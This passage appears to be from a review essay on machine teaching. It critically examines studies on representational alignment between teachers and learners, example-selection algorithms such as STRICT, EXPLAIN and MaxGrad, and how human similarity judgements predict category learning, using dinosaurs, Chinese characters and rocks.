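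Participants could also have used a shortcut. An error-free teacher labels exactly one cell in every column, however badly aligned it is, so a participant who noticed this could have labelled the whole grid correctly with any of the teachers. The more participants did this, the less alignment should matter. The positive correlations suggest that most did not, or at least not consistently.

Two other experiments used the same kind of dinosaurs to study how people generalise from very few examples. *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?*, by Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues, describes one in which 70 people saw just two dinosaurs. Each came with genetic information about three unseen species, for example 25 per cent from the first and 75 per cent from the second. Participants then said which species each new dinosaur was most closely related to. People with the same information agreed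 with one another 68 per cent of the time, and individuals gave matching answers on two different sets of dinosaurs 74 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance.

Malaviya and colleagues compared these answers with several models. A prototype model, in which people imagine a typical member of each species and compare new dinosaurs with it, had an average error of 1.400, compared with 2.584 for a nearest-neighbour model. The prototype model may have done better partly because the researchers adjusted its prototypes to better match the participants' answers, while the nearest-neighbour model had nothing to adjust.

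That result undermines GRADE less than it may seem to. When each category has one example with a single definite label, the simplest prototype of the category is that example, so the two models make the same predictions. Their predictions differ if people imagine a typical member that differs from the example, as the participants must have done for species they had never seen.

Malaviya, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Learning from Limited Data*, arranged 400 dinosaurs on a two-dimensional grid and asked 41 people to sort them into eight species using only four examples, again with mixed ancestry. Even in this purpose-built space, people's answers only partly resembled those of a model that weighs all four examples by how near they are. The less common species covered a smaller part of the grid than the model predicted. Malaviya and colleagues think people may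 favour the more common species because the task asks only for the most likely one.

### An accurate teacher or an aligned one?

Sucholutsky and colleagues also claim that an aligned teacher that makes many errors can teach people as well as an accurate but misaligned one. In their example, students of a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 do about as well as students of a teacher with an error rate of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8.

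All participants learned from error-free teachers. To simulate teachers with errors, the researchers changed some of the correct labels at random and scored the same answers again. They did this because testing every combination of error and alignment on people would have cost too much.

The effect of rescoring follows from arithmetic. Let a be a person's accuracy with the original labels, e the error rate and k the number of categories. If each changed label is equally likely to become any of the others, the average new score is

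a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e ÷ (k − 1)

The first part counts correct answers whose label is unchanged. The second counts wrong answers that match the new label. With four categories and an error rate of 0.4, a score of 80 per cent drops to about 51 per cent. Because the new score depends only on the old one, the rescored results add no information about how people learn.

The rescored figures do answer a narrower question. If a teacher presented neat categories when the real ones had scattered exceptions, like a field guide that leaves out the odd-looking species, people would learn the neat version. The rescored figure is the score they would then get on the real categories.

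Rescoring does not capture the effects of a teacher having the wrong labels for its own examples. Such a teacher would also choose different cells. In the quadrant layout with an error rate of 0.4, the average position of the cells labelled as top left shifts from row 2, column 2 to about row 2.8, column 2.8, so the examples move towards the middle of the grid. People might also notice that a label looks wrong and ignore it, or trust it and mislabel everything around it.

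Even taken at face value, the average trend supports a smaller trade-off than the one in the example. On the blank grid, a difference of 0.5 in alignment is worth about 10.5 points. If people taught by the aligned teacher score 75 per cent and there are four categories, those 10.5 points make up for an error rate of about 0.16. To make up for 0.4, the trend would have to be a good deal steeper, as it may be in some conditions, or the scores would have to be low to begin with. (At the average slope, the two teachers come out equal if their students originally scored about 34 and 45 per cent.)

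The simulations test the trade-off directly, since the simulated students learn from wrong labels. They show that the trade-off can occur for a student who believes every label and copies the nearest one. Whether it occurs in people is still unknown, and an experiment with even a few error-prone teachers would do much to settle the question.

### Matching students to teachers

If both alignment and accuracy matter, a school could use both to match students with teachers. The GRADE-Match procedure calculates a student's alignment with each teacher, then uses that and the teacher's error rate to look up the student's expected score on the curve from the simulations. It assigns the student to the teacher with the highest expected score.

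Sucholutsky and colleagues tested it only on simulated students, in two kinds of school. Each row of a six-by-six grid was a category. In the unclustered school, 1,000 students and 30 teachers each had an independently shuffled grid. In the clustered school, there were ten groups of 50 students, and students within a group saw things in nearly the same way. There were only five teachers, so at least half of the groups had no teacher like them. Teachers' error rates ranged from 0 to 0.5. A student passed by getting 45 per cent of the cells right, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing.

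The researchers compared GRADE-Match with random assignment and with giving every student the teacher with the lowest error rate. They also worked out the best possible assignment from the scores each student would actually get with each teacher.

| Assignment | Average score, unclustered | Pass rate, unclustered | Average score, clustered | Pass rate, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 9% | 33% | 12% |
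| Everyone to the most accurate teacher | 39% | 20% | 37% | 18% |
| GRADE-Match | 39% | 23% | 38% | 20% |
| Best possible | 49% | 54% | 43% | 32% |

GRADE-Match clearly beats random assignment, but it has almost no advantage over choosing the most accurate teacher. The average score is the same in the unclustered school and one point higher in the clustered one, with standard errors of up to a point. The advantage was larger in the first version of the work, at one and two points respectively, but that version simulated fewer schools.

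The gains go mostly to students who already do well. In the unclustered school, the top tenth's average rose from 57 per cent with the most accurate teacher to 61 per cent with GRADE-Match, while the bottom tenth's fell from 25 per cent to 24 per cent. Results for simulated students on the dinosaur grid were similar, with average gains of one point in the unclustered school and two in the clustered one.

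The most accurate teacher is hard to beat partly because its error rate is very low. With 30 teachers whose error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the best has an expected error rate of under 2 per cent. With five, it is about 8 per cent, which leaves a little more room for alignment to make up the difference. Matching might do better in a school where even the best teacher was often wrong.

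In the unclustered school, the best possible assignment improves on random assignment by 16 points and GRADE-Match by 6. Sucholutsky and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch in the curve. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the best assignment uses the actual scores and so benefits from every lucky combination of student and examples. But the gap also fits the earlier point that two teachers with the same alignment score can teach very differently.

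A real school would also have to measure every student's similarity space and every teacher's error rate, which the simulation supplies at no cost.

### One teacher for a whole class

A teacher can also adapt to students who represent things differently. The adaptive teacher in GRADE chooses examples using an accurate model of every student in its class, rather than its own similarity space. It draws 100 random sets of examples, with one from each category, predicts how each student would do with each set, and shows the set with the highest average score.

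Sucholutsky and colleagues used this teacher to help the students who did worst under GRADE-Match in the clustered school. They moved these students into its class, starting with the weakest, until the next student would no longer benefit. Some students gained up to 10 percentage points over what they would have scored with their original teacher. A teacher without errors could take all 50 students of one cluster before results got worse, while a teacher with errors could take fewer.

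The benefit falls as the class grows, because all the students see the same examples. A cell in the middle of a row for one student may be at the end of it for another, and the more their grids differ, the harder it is to find a set that suits everyone. If the students represent things alike, class size hardly matters. With six categories of six cells, there are 46,656 possible sets, and the teacher tries only 100. A more thorough search could raise scores in classes of any size, but it wouldn't remove the conflict between students whose grids differ.

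In GRADE the number of examples is fixed, so a diverse class pays in accuracy. A teacher free to show more could pay in examples instead. Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, study a teacher that shows the same sequence of examples to a varied group of simulated learners and knows exactly how each of them learns. They prove that the whole class can reach the target to within an error of ε with a number of examples on the order of

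min(d, N) × log(1 ÷ ε)

where d is the number of dimensions of the problem and N is the number of learners. Suppose the problem has 10 dimensions. The bound for a class of five is then five times the bound for a single learner. For a class of 100 it is only ten times as high, and adding more students doesn't raise it further.

All the students have to sit through all the examples, including those meant for others. Splitting the class reduces this burden, but the teacher then has to prepare and teach several lessons. In their experiments, Yeo and colleagues found that dividing the class into groups of similar learners was a good compromise between the students' time and the teacher's work.

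## Do examples chosen in a human similarity space teach real images better?

In GRADE, the researchers built the learner's similarity space into the task. With photographs or medical scans, nobody knows that space in advance, so a machine teacher has to substitute either a network's features or a space built from people's judgements. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, tried both on handwritten Chinese characters. People learned far more from the examples chosen in the human space, but the space was not the only thing that changed, so something else might also have helped.

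### A learner who switches between rules

The program, EXPLAIN, extends STRICT, which Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*. STRICT's simulated learner holds a rule, such as "butterflies have bright wings and moths don't", whereas GRADE's simulated students copy the nearest example. Each rule is a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary through the feature space. It gives every image x a score h(x) that is positive on the butterfly side and negative on the moth side, and is further from zero the further the image lies from the boundary.

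The learner starts with a rule picked at random and keeps it as long as the labels agree with it. When a label contradicts the rule, the learner draws again from the whole set of rules, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weight of a rule h is

weight(h) = P₀(h) × the product of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(a × |h(x)|)) over all examples x that contradict h

P₀(h) is the probability that the learner starts with h, and a is how strongly the learner reacts to contradictions. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the posterior, the probability of each rule after the examples so far. The contradicted rule stays in the draw, so the learner can pick it again by chance.

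The learner that Devidze and colleagues studied cut a rule's weight by the same factor each time an example contradicted it. In STRICT, the cut depends on where the image lies. When a is 2, a rule keeps 45 per cent of its weight if it gives an image a wrong score of size 0.1, but only 1.8 per cent if the wrong score has size 2. A mismatch between the teacher's space and the learner's can therefore do harm. If the score has size 2 in the teacher's space but only 0.1 in the learner's, the teacher will treat the rule as ruled out when the learner may well return to it.

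The teacher has the same aim as in Devidze and colleagues' study, the smallest lesson that meets an error target. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, so STRICT adds one image at a time, always the one with the largest

gain(x) = the sum of weight(h) × (1 − f) × error(h) over all rules h that x contradicts

Here f is the factor by which x would multiply the weight of h, and error(h) is the share of images that h gets wrong.

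Suppose there are three equally likely rules. One is correct, one goes by colour and gets half the images wrong, and one goes by size and gets a fifth wrong. One image contradicts the colour rule and would leave that rule 10 per cent of its weight. The image's gain is the weight it removes times the rule's error rate, which is ⅓ × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.15. A second image contradicts the size rule and would leave that rule 2 per cent of its weight, for a gain of ⅓ × 0.98 × 0.2, or 0.065. STRICT shows the first image. Another image like it would now gain only 0.015, so STRICT shows the second image next. After these two images, the expected error has dropped from 23 per cent to 5 per cent.

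Singla and colleagues prove a limit on how many images this step-by-step choice needs. With 100 equally likely rules and a target error of 10 per cent, STRICT needs at most about seven times as many images as the shortest lesson that would bring the error down to 0.05 per cent. In simulations, teaching with any value of a from 1 to 5 worked about as well as teaching with the true one.

### What EXPLAIN adds

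Mac Aodha and colleagues noticed that STRICT tends to pick outliers. An unusual image may contradict many wrong rules and still give the learner a poor idea of the category. The image also comes with only a label, so learners have to work out which part of it matters.

EXPLAIN therefore shows a heatmap over each teaching image after the learner has answered. The map highlights the regions that contributed most to a network's recognition of the correct category, and the screen alternates between the plain image and the map every half second. When choosing images, EXPLAIN multiplies the rules' weights by two more factors for each image:

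E = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × difficulty of the heatmap))

D = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−g × average squared distance to the other images in the category))

The factors E and D both lie between 0.5 and 1, and lower values make an image a better candidate. E is lower for images with clear heatmaps, and D is lower for images that resemble others of their kind. The program estimates difficulty from the heatmap's entropy, which is low when the map has sharply marked spots and high when much of it is half lit.

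EXPLAIN used the features of an image network as its similarity space, with 64 numbers per image. The researchers had trained the network from scratch on each dataset. They doubted that learners represented the images in the same way, but these features needed no extra annotation.

### Results with the network's features

The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each was randomly assigned a dataset and a teaching method, with about 40 people in each combination. They saw 20 teaching images, guessed the category of each and then got feedback. They then took a test on 20 new images without feedback.

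One dataset had five species of butterfly, three of which look much alike. Another had scans of retinas that were healthy or had one of two diseases. The third had three Chinese characters, meaning grass, mound and stem, in many people's handwriting. Guessing would score 20 per cent on the butterflies and 33 per cent on the other two.

| Dataset | Random images, labels only | Random images with heatmaps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
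|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.20% | 67.31% | 65.00% | 68.33% |
| Retinal scans | 51.05% | 62.58% | 64.63% | 72.38% |
| Chinese characters | 47.05% | 58.90% | 51.91% | 46.35% |

On the retinal scans, heatmaps helped even when the images were random, and EXPLAIN did best. The butterfly scores are too close to rank the methods. On the characters, EXPLAIN came last, 12.55 points behind random images with the same kind of heatmap, so something about its choice of images hurt learning there.

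Mac Aodha and colleagues traced the problem to the fourth image in the sequence, which belonged to the same category as the third but looked very different. The vast majority of learners got it wrong. The researchers suspected that this early surprise had biased learners, who later did worse on the character for grass.

### The same characters in a human space

To test whether the network's space was the problem, Mac Aodha and colleagues built another from people's judgements. They showed 51 workers grids of 24 characters and asked them to group the characters by appearance, without saying what the categories were. Whenever a worker put A and B in one group and C in another, they counted this as a judgement that A is more like B than like C. The groupings produced 414,160 of these judgements, which an algorithm turned into a five-dimensional space.

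The workers had much less to do than that number suggests. Sorting 24 characters into three groups of eight produces 24 × 7 × 16, or 2,688 triplets. At that rate about 154 grids would be enough, or three per worker, with each character appearing about five times.

A further 81 learners were then taught with images chosen in the new space.

| Method | Network's space | Human space |
|---|---|---|
| STRICT | 51.91% | 53.06% |
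| EXPLAIN | 46.35% | 65.44% |

EXPLAIN gained 19 points and STRICT about one. Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) cite this experiment in *Visual Knowledge Tracing* as showing that representations closer to human perception improve learning. That may well be what happened here, but the experiment's design doesn't establish it.

Differences between individual learners are unlikely to explain the revised EXPLAIN's gain over the original. Wang and Vasconcelos (2021) taught the same characters in *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition* and report standard deviations of 13 to 24 points among their learners. If the standard deviation here was about 20 points, the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from about 10 to 28 points. The interval for the revised version's 6.5-point lead over random images with heatmaps runs from about −2 to 15, so it is not clear whether this version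 taught better than random choice.

### What else changed?

Mac Aodha and colleagues also replaced the automatic difficulty scores with their own. They looked at all 717 heatmaps, judged 589 good and the rest bad, and scored the good ones 0 and the bad ones 1,000.

This change gave the heatmaps far more influence on the choice of images. With the automatic score, a map's difficulty can't exceed about 0.37 before a small adjustment for category averages, so E varies only from 0.50 to about 0.59. With the hand-set scores, E is 0.50 for a good map and 1 for a bad one, so an image with a bad heatmap had to be much more informative than its rivals to be chosen.

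The hand-set scores could even have cured the original problem by themselves. One of the bad heatmaps belonged to a "grass" unlike the others in its category, and Mac Aodha and colleagues put the poor map down to the odd handwriting. Marking such maps as bad keeps some strange characters out of the lesson whatever space the teacher uses. (They also found, though, that characters with bad maps did not necessarily lie between categories, so the two kinds of difficulty overlap only in part.)

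STRICT's results support the same conclusion. It uses the space to define its rules and their scores, so a better space should have helped it too, but it barely improved. It doesn't use heatmaps or the preference for representative images. Either the hand-set scores accounted for much of the gain, or a human space helps mainly when the teacher uses it to find typical examples.

The second possibility is complicated by the factor D, which depends on the scale of the distances. The researchers kept g at 1 in both spaces. If two images have average squared distances of 1 and 2, their values of D are 0.73 and 0.88, which differ enough to affect the choice. If the space were scaled up so that the squared distances were 10 and 20, both values would be almost exactly 1 and the preference for typical images would disappear. Changing the space may therefore have changed how strongly EXPLAIN favoured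 typical images, as well as which images counted as typical.

A human space may also help simply by removing misleading images. Before teaching, the program discards images that the best available rule gets wrong. The network had learned from the labels, so it could have placed a very odd "grass" character among the other grasses, which would keep it in the pool. In a space built from appearance, the same character might lie among the mounds and be discarded. This would be a benefit of using human judgements, but asking a few people which images look misleading could achieve it too.

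The comparison also rests on four sequences, because EXPLAIN and STRICT each computed one sequence per space and showed it to everyone. If a single bad fourth image can spoil a lesson, another sequence from the same space might have led to quite different scores. The random conditions are less affected by this because each learner saw a different selection.

The human-space conditions also came from a separate, later run. Workers in that run were randomly assigned to EXPLAIN or STRICT, but no one was randomly assigned to a space. STRICT scores were similar in the two runs, so a large difference between the groups of workers is less likely but still possible.

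Two more conditions would separate the main explanations. One would use the network's space with hand-set scores, and the other would use the human space with automatic scores. The experiment would still be small, even with several sequences for each condition.

Better task fit probably doesn't explain the gain. The network had learned to separate these characters, while the workers who made the human space didn't know the categories, so the network's space probably fitted the task better. EXPLAIN still taught worse with it, as we would expect if alignment with the learner matters independently of task fit. But Mac Aodha and colleagues report neither the task fit of the two spaces nor an alignment score for the network's space, so the experiment cannot show how much learning improves with a given increase in alignment.

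### Other lessons built on human judgements

Singla and colleagues had already used spaces that came from people. To teach butterflies and moths, they asked 60 untrained workers to label 160 images. An algorithm then fitted a two-dimensional arrangement of the images, together with a boundary for each worker, to the workers' answers. Some workers tended to mistake certain moths for butterflies, so the wrong rules STRICT had to correct were ones that real beginners use. To teach people to spot an endangered woodpecker, Singla and colleagues used 13 features that other workers had marked in the pictures, such as crown colour. A third task used drawings of invented insects with two known features.

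The study had 1,600 workers. Those taught by STRICT did significantly better on new images than untaught workers in all three tasks. STRICT's advantage over random examples was less certain, just reaching significance for the invented insects (p = 0.05) but not for the woodpeckers (p = 0.07). Singla and colleagues describe STRICT as better than random examples on the butterflies and moths too, but give no significance test. The study shows that a space made from human judgements can support useful lessons. They didn't try a network's features, so we can't tell from this study whether a machine's space would have done as well.

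A space made by a crowd may also differ from the space of any one learner. *Context Embedding Networks* (2017) is based on the idea that both people's own preferences and the other images on the screen influence how they group images. One person may sort by shape and another by colour. Mac Aodha and colleagues merged 51 workers' groupings into one space, which averages over these differences.

Cost is another drawback. Adding one object to a human similarity space costs about 15 cents, according to *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011), whereas a program that computes similarity from pixels can place a new image at once. But human judgements can draw on knowledge that isn't in the picture. The space in that paper reflected the difference between vowels and consonants, which can't be worked out from the shapes of the letters.

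### Good teaching with an ordinary network

Wang and Vasconcelos did not use a human similarity space, yet they obtained much higher scores on the Chinese characters. They used a network trained on ImageNet to stand in for the student. They reasoned that such a network, like a typical worker, is generally good at recognising images but has no expertise in the subject.

Their method, MaxGrad, finds the image that the network gets most badly wrong, adds it to the lesson, and retrains the network on the whole lesson so far. It repeats these steps until the lesson has 20 images. An extended version, CMaxGrad, also explains each of the learner's mistakes. If a learner mistakes a stem for a mound, the screen shows the stem next to a real mound and marks the regions where they differ. As in 2018, people saw 20 teaching images and 20 test images, and 40 learners took part in each experiment.

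| Lesson on the Chinese characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random images, labels only (2018) | 47.05% |
| EXPLAIN in the human space (2018) | 65.44% |
| Random images with explained mistakes | 71.13% |
| MaxGrad, labels only | 81.89% |
| CMaxGrad | 84.63% |

Learners scored higher even with random images and explained mistakes than with EXPLAIN in the human space. Some of that advantage may come from extra examples, since learners saw a second labelled picture for every mistake. But MaxGrad, which gave no explanations, also beat EXPLAIN, by 16 points.

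The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the space, because the algorithms differ, the workers took part years apart, and Wang and Vasconcelos copied the older scores from the earlier work instead of rerunning those conditions. They also didn't measure how closely their network's space matched the learners'. It may have been closer than the one EXPLAIN started with, because a general network may represent the characters more as a beginner would, while one trained to recognise these three represents them as an expert would. But the result shows that a teacher can do very well on these images without collecting any similarity judgements.

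It also casts doubt on the idea that EXPLAIN failed simply because it showed a strange character early. Wang and Vasconcelos note that their own methods often choose unusual images, including blurred or partly hidden ones, which they think make learners focus on the features that matter. Perhaps odd examples help once the learner has seen enough ordinary ones.

### Correcting the space during the lesson

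A teacher can also watch how each student answers and adjust. Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, did this with a network of similarities, in which every image is linked to the others by

similarity(i, j) = exp(−c × squared distance(i, j))

When a student names an image, correctly or not, the program spreads that answer along the links. It makes its prediction for an unseen image by averaging the predictions for that image's neighbours, weighted by similarity much as in the exemplar model. It then shows the image that would most reduce the predicted errors on all the remaining images if the student got it right.

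Johns and colleagues tested this on Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed animals and leaves, with 25 to 35 people for each combination of dataset and method.

| Method | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Adapts to the student's answers | 0.73 |
| Random images | 0.67 |
| Image with the worst predicted answer | 0.66 |
| Fixed sequence that assumes every answer is right | 0.64 |
| Only the central images of each category | 0.58 |

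The adaptive and fixed sequences used the same similarity space and the same rule for choosing images, so the nine-point difference between them came from adapting to the student. The fixed sequence did slightly worse than random images, much as EXPLAIN's first sequence did on the characters.

The low score for central images suggests that GRADE's method may not transfer well to photographs. People who repeatedly saw the same few central images did well on those during the lesson but failed to generalise. The leaves posed a related problem, because each category was a genus containing several species that look different. Learners often assumed that a category had one typical appearance and concentrated on a single species. The adaptive teacher did no better than random choice on this dataset.

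The features came from a network that Johns and colleagues had adjusted using the correct labels. They chose it over hand-designed features, which had done worse in early trials, partly because it arranged images of the same category more smoothly, which concerns how well the features fit the task. They assumed, without testing, that the space also resembled the students' own sense of similarity. They expected a better aligned space to help equally all methods that model the student's probable answers. The later results on the Chinese characters don't support this, since EXPLAIN gained much more than STRICT, although the hand-set scores may be the reason.

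Johns and colleagues suggest estimating a student's sense of similarity during the lesson, along with what the student knows. Kondapaneni and colleagues developed part of this approach. For each of three datasets, they had 150 people classify a series of randomly chosen images, with feedback, and trained models to predict each person's next answer from the previous ones. The models learn a shared set of visual features from people's right and wrong answers, so they don't need separate similarity judgments. On butterflies and retinal scans, models that used each learner's history predicted answers better than models that didn't. On artificial objects that people found hard to learn, a model with one fixed set of rules for everyone did slightly better.

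Kondapaneni and colleagues propose using these features to choose teaching examples, but they did not test any lessons made that way. Nor did Wang and Vasconcelos repeat the comparison of a human space with a network's. Someone else may have done so, but the direct evidence from these studies comes from one set of three Chinese characters. (Changing the images themselves with the help of a human-aligned network is a different approach, with its own experiments.)

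## Can people's similarity judgements forecast what they will find easy to learn?

In the experiment on Chinese characters, the teacher used a human similarity space to choose its examples. A more modest use is forecasting which images and categories people will find hard. A space might correctly forecast that people confuse granite with a similar rock and still help little in deciding which pieces of granite to show them. But a machine teacher uses such forecasts to choose examples, so they need to be at least roughly right.

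### Why physical measurements are not enough

Experimenters often measure the items instead of asking people about them, which is less work, and assume that equal steps in size, pitch or brightness are equal steps for the learner too. Roark, Plaut and Holt (2022) question this assumption in *A neural network model of the effect of prior experience with regularities on subsequent category learning*. In their simulations, long experience shaped how the network represented each dimension, and this strongly constrained which categories it could then learn easily. Learning depended on how the items were distributed in the learner's space, which could differ from how the experimenter had laid them out. Roark and colleagues compared the network with people who had learned categories of sounds, of images and of the two combined. The comparison shows that such a mechanism could explain the human results,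 but it does not directly measure anyone's similarity space.

An invented example shows how physical measurements could mislead a teacher. Grey patches reflect between 10 and 80 per cent of the light, and the teacher labels the patch at 20 "dark" and the one at 70 "light". A patch at 40 is physically closer to the dark example (a difference of 20 against 30). But if perceived brightness grows with the natural logarithm of the light reflected, the patch is 0.69 from the dark example and 0.56 from the light one, so a nearest-neighbour learner would call it light.

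### From choices to predicted ease

*Predicting the Ease of Human Category Learning Using Radial Basis Function Networks* (Roads and Mozer, 2021) uses similarity judgements alone to forecast how difficult categories are to learn. First, a participant sees a query image with eight reference images and picks the references most like the query. If the participant picks two, each of them must seem more like the query than each of the other six, so a single display gives 12 comparisons.

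To turn these choices into a psychological embedding, an algorithm needs a rule for how likely each choice is, given where the images lie. A similarity kernel, such as the exponential curve in the exemplar model, converts distance into similarity. Then

P(reference r is picked) = similarity(query, r) ÷ (summed similarity of the query to all references not yet picked)

Suppose the steepness constant c is 2, one reference lies 0.5 from the query and the other seven lie 2 away. The nearest reference has a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.368, and the others have 0.018 each, so the probability of picking the nearest one first is about 74 per cent. If the algorithm had put all eight at the same distance, the probability would be 12.5 per cent. The algorithm moves the points and adjusts the kernel to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

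An image's predicted ease is, in simple terms, the probability that a learner who knows the other images would label it correctly:

ease(i) = (summed similarity of i to other images in its category) ÷ (summed similarity of i to all other images)

A category's predicted ease is the average over its images. The similarity judgements determine every adjustable number in the forecast, so it can be made before anyone is taught anything.

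Roads and Mozer tested the forecasts in two training experiments and found that predicted ease correlated strongly with how well people learned. The exemplar version predicted learning better than counts made directly from the raw judgements or a prototype version, which compares each image with a typical member of each category. An embedding may predict learning better than counts because it combines evidence from different judgements. If people find A similar to B and B similar to C, the algorithm can infer something about how similar A and C are, even if nobody compared them.

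The two experiments tested forecasts of difficulty. Roads and Mozer suggest using predicted ease to order a lesson from easy to hard, but a correct ranking of the images doesn't show that learners gain from seeing them in that order.

In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar found that the exemplar model also predicted the learning of rock categories better than the prototype model did, even when the categories were large and the test came after a delay.

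### A similarity space for rocks

That study belongs to a long series on how novices learn to classify rocks. There are far too many ways to arrange a geology lesson to test them all on students. In *Toward the development of a feature-space representation*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2017) proposed running the alternatives through a model of human learning first, then testing only the most promising ones on people.

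The model needed a similarity space, so the researchers collected 360 pictures of rocks, 12 for each of 30 types. Ten types were igneous, ten metamorphic and ten sedimentary. In one study, 82 students judged the similarity of every pair among 30 representative pictures, one for each type. In another, 274 students judged pairs drawn at random from the whole set. None of the students knew how to classify rocks.

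Sanders and Nosofsky (2020), in *Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space*, report a total of 198,555 similarity judgements. Even this many covered the 64,620 possible pairs sparsely. Most pairs had only one or two judgements, and many had none.

Multidimensional scaling gave a space of eight dimensions. The clearest were lightness, grain size, roughness, shininess, how organised the rock looks (neat layers or fragments stuck together at random) and how warm or vivid its colours are. A seventh had something to do with shape, and the eighth ran from red to green. (The three broad families are scattered across the space, as Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, discovered, so teaching them is a different problem from teaching the 30 types.)

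To test whether other pictures would produce the same space, Sanders and Nosofsky repeated the procedure with 120 new pictures of the same types of rock, and also asked people to rate six of the features directly. The new dimensions for lightness, shininess, colour and grain size matched the ratings well, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.92, but the correlations were only 0.57 for organisation and 0.54 for roughness. So a good part of the space is stable, but some of it depends on which rocks people happened to compare, or on noise in sparse data.

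### Forecasting which rocks people confuse

Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, in *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, combined the eight-dimensional space with the exemplar model. They had novices learn real rock categories from different selections of pictures, and varied how similar the categories were to one another. With few adjustable parameters, the model accounted well for how accurately people classified individual pictures and whole categories, and for which categories they mixed up.

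In a later experiment, 133 people learned to identify rocks from the 120 new pictures. Each person learned ten types, which were all igneous, all metamorphic, or a mixture from the three families. They practised with feedback on two pictures of each type, seeing each picture 12 times. They were then tested on those pictures and two new ones of each type. The researchers left out eight people who scored below 60 per cent.

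In *Using Deep-Learning Representations of Complex Natural Stimuli as Input to Psychological Models*, Sanders and Nosofsky (2018) report that people got nearly all the practised pictures right in every condition. On new pictures, where guessing would score 10 per cent, they scored nearly 80 per cent in the mixed condition and about 60 per cent in the other two.

Some types appeared in more than one condition, which was a demanding test of the space. Diorite and granite are both pale and coarse-grained, so diorite should be harder to learn among the igneous rocks, which include granite, than in the mixed set, which doesn't. Anthracite, a shiny black coal, should be harder in the mixed set, where it appears alongside obsidian, a shiny black volcanic glass. The model predicted both differences correctly.

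Under the formula, an image's predicted ease depends on which other categories are in the lesson. Suppose a diorite has a summed similarity of 0.6 to other diorites, 0.3 to granites and 0.1 to everything else. Its predicted ease is 60 per cent when the lesson includes granite and 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 86 per cent, when it doesn't. A difficulty score for a single image therefore means little without a list of the categories the learner must choose between.

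Sanders and Nosofsky also tried other spaces in the same model. For one, they trained ten copies of ResNet50, a standard image network, to predict where people's judgements would place a rock. The networks were trained on 180 of the original pictures, and their average prediction accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the positions of 90 pictures left out of training. Such networks can place new rocks in the space without any further judgements from people. The remaining spaces used ResNet50's own 2,048 features, either unchanged or with weights chosen to fit people's similarity judgements.

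The table shows how well each space fitted people's answers. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the model explains. BIC measures misfit plus a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better. All five versions adjusted only the steepness constant c to the learning data.

| Similarity space | R² | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the same 120 rocks | 0.897 | 9,016 |
| Human space as predicted by trained networks | 0.882 | 11,553 |
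| ResNet50, unweighted | 0.781 | 17,964 |
| ResNet50, weighted to fit judgements of the 360 earlier rocks | 0.797 | 17,217 |
| ResNet50, weighted to fit judgements of the same 120 rocks | 0.861 | 12,939 |

The human space fitted best. Even when weighted using judgements of the rocks in the experiment, ResNet50's features did worse than the networks trained to imitate the human space, which had used no judgements of those rocks. This is better evidence for the value of human similarity judgements than the experiment on Chinese characters gave, because only the space changed while the people, pictures and learning model stayed the same. But it is evidence about forecasting learning, not about choosing examples, because all the learners in a condition practised on the same pictures and none of the spaces was used to choose them.

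The R² values also overstate how good the forecasts are. Each picture had ten possible answers, most of which people rarely gave, and predicting that those answers are rare raises a model's R². Suppose people label every rock correctly 80 per cent of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other nine answers. A model that predicted 60 per cent for every rock, with mistakes also spread evenly, would have an R² of 0.92 even though it badly underestimated how easy the rocks were.

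The rock model made just this kind of mistake. It captured many of the confusions but consistently underestimated how often people would be right.

### The search for better training examples

The same fault had appeared in *Model-Guided Search for Optimal Natural-Science-Category Training Exemplars* (Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, 2019). Xiaojin Zhu, the lead author of the overview of machine teaching, was on that team. This study did test the choice of examples, comparing four conditions that differed in the training pictures. It used the exemplar model to predict how well people would learn in each.

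The model's most notable success was predicting that people would classify new rocks significantly better after seeing a wide range of examples from each category than after concentrating on a small set. Johns and colleagues' result with photographs is consistent with this, since their learners did worst when they saw only the central images of each category.

A simple case shows why the exemplar model makes this prediction. Suppose the members of a category are spread along a line from 0 to 10. A new item at 9 is 3 units from the nearest stored example for a learner who has studied only items at 4, 5 and 6, but a learner who has studied items at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 already has an example at that point.

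But many reasonable similarity spaces would lead to the same advice, because a broad selection of examples is likely to cover a category well however one measures similarity. The four conditions used different examples but did not vary the similarity space used to choose them. The result therefore supports using the exemplar model to plan lessons, but gives much weaker support to the idea that the model must use a human similarity space to do so.

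The model also made systematic errors. Nosofsky and colleagues suspected that the eight-dimensional space underestimated how similar rocks of the same type seemed to learners. When they extended the model to correct for this, it fitted all four conditions much better.

### What the judgements left out

In their 2018 report, Sanders and Nosofsky made such a correction by letting similarity fall more slowly with distance when two rocks belonged to the same category than when they didn't. The model used two steepness constants instead of one and took the rocks' positions from the trained networks. It reproduced average accuracy on old and new pictures in the three conditions with an R² of 0.97, though six averages are easy to fit. The correction is also crude because it applies the same pair of constants to every category, so it can't identify the types that are unusually easy to recognise.

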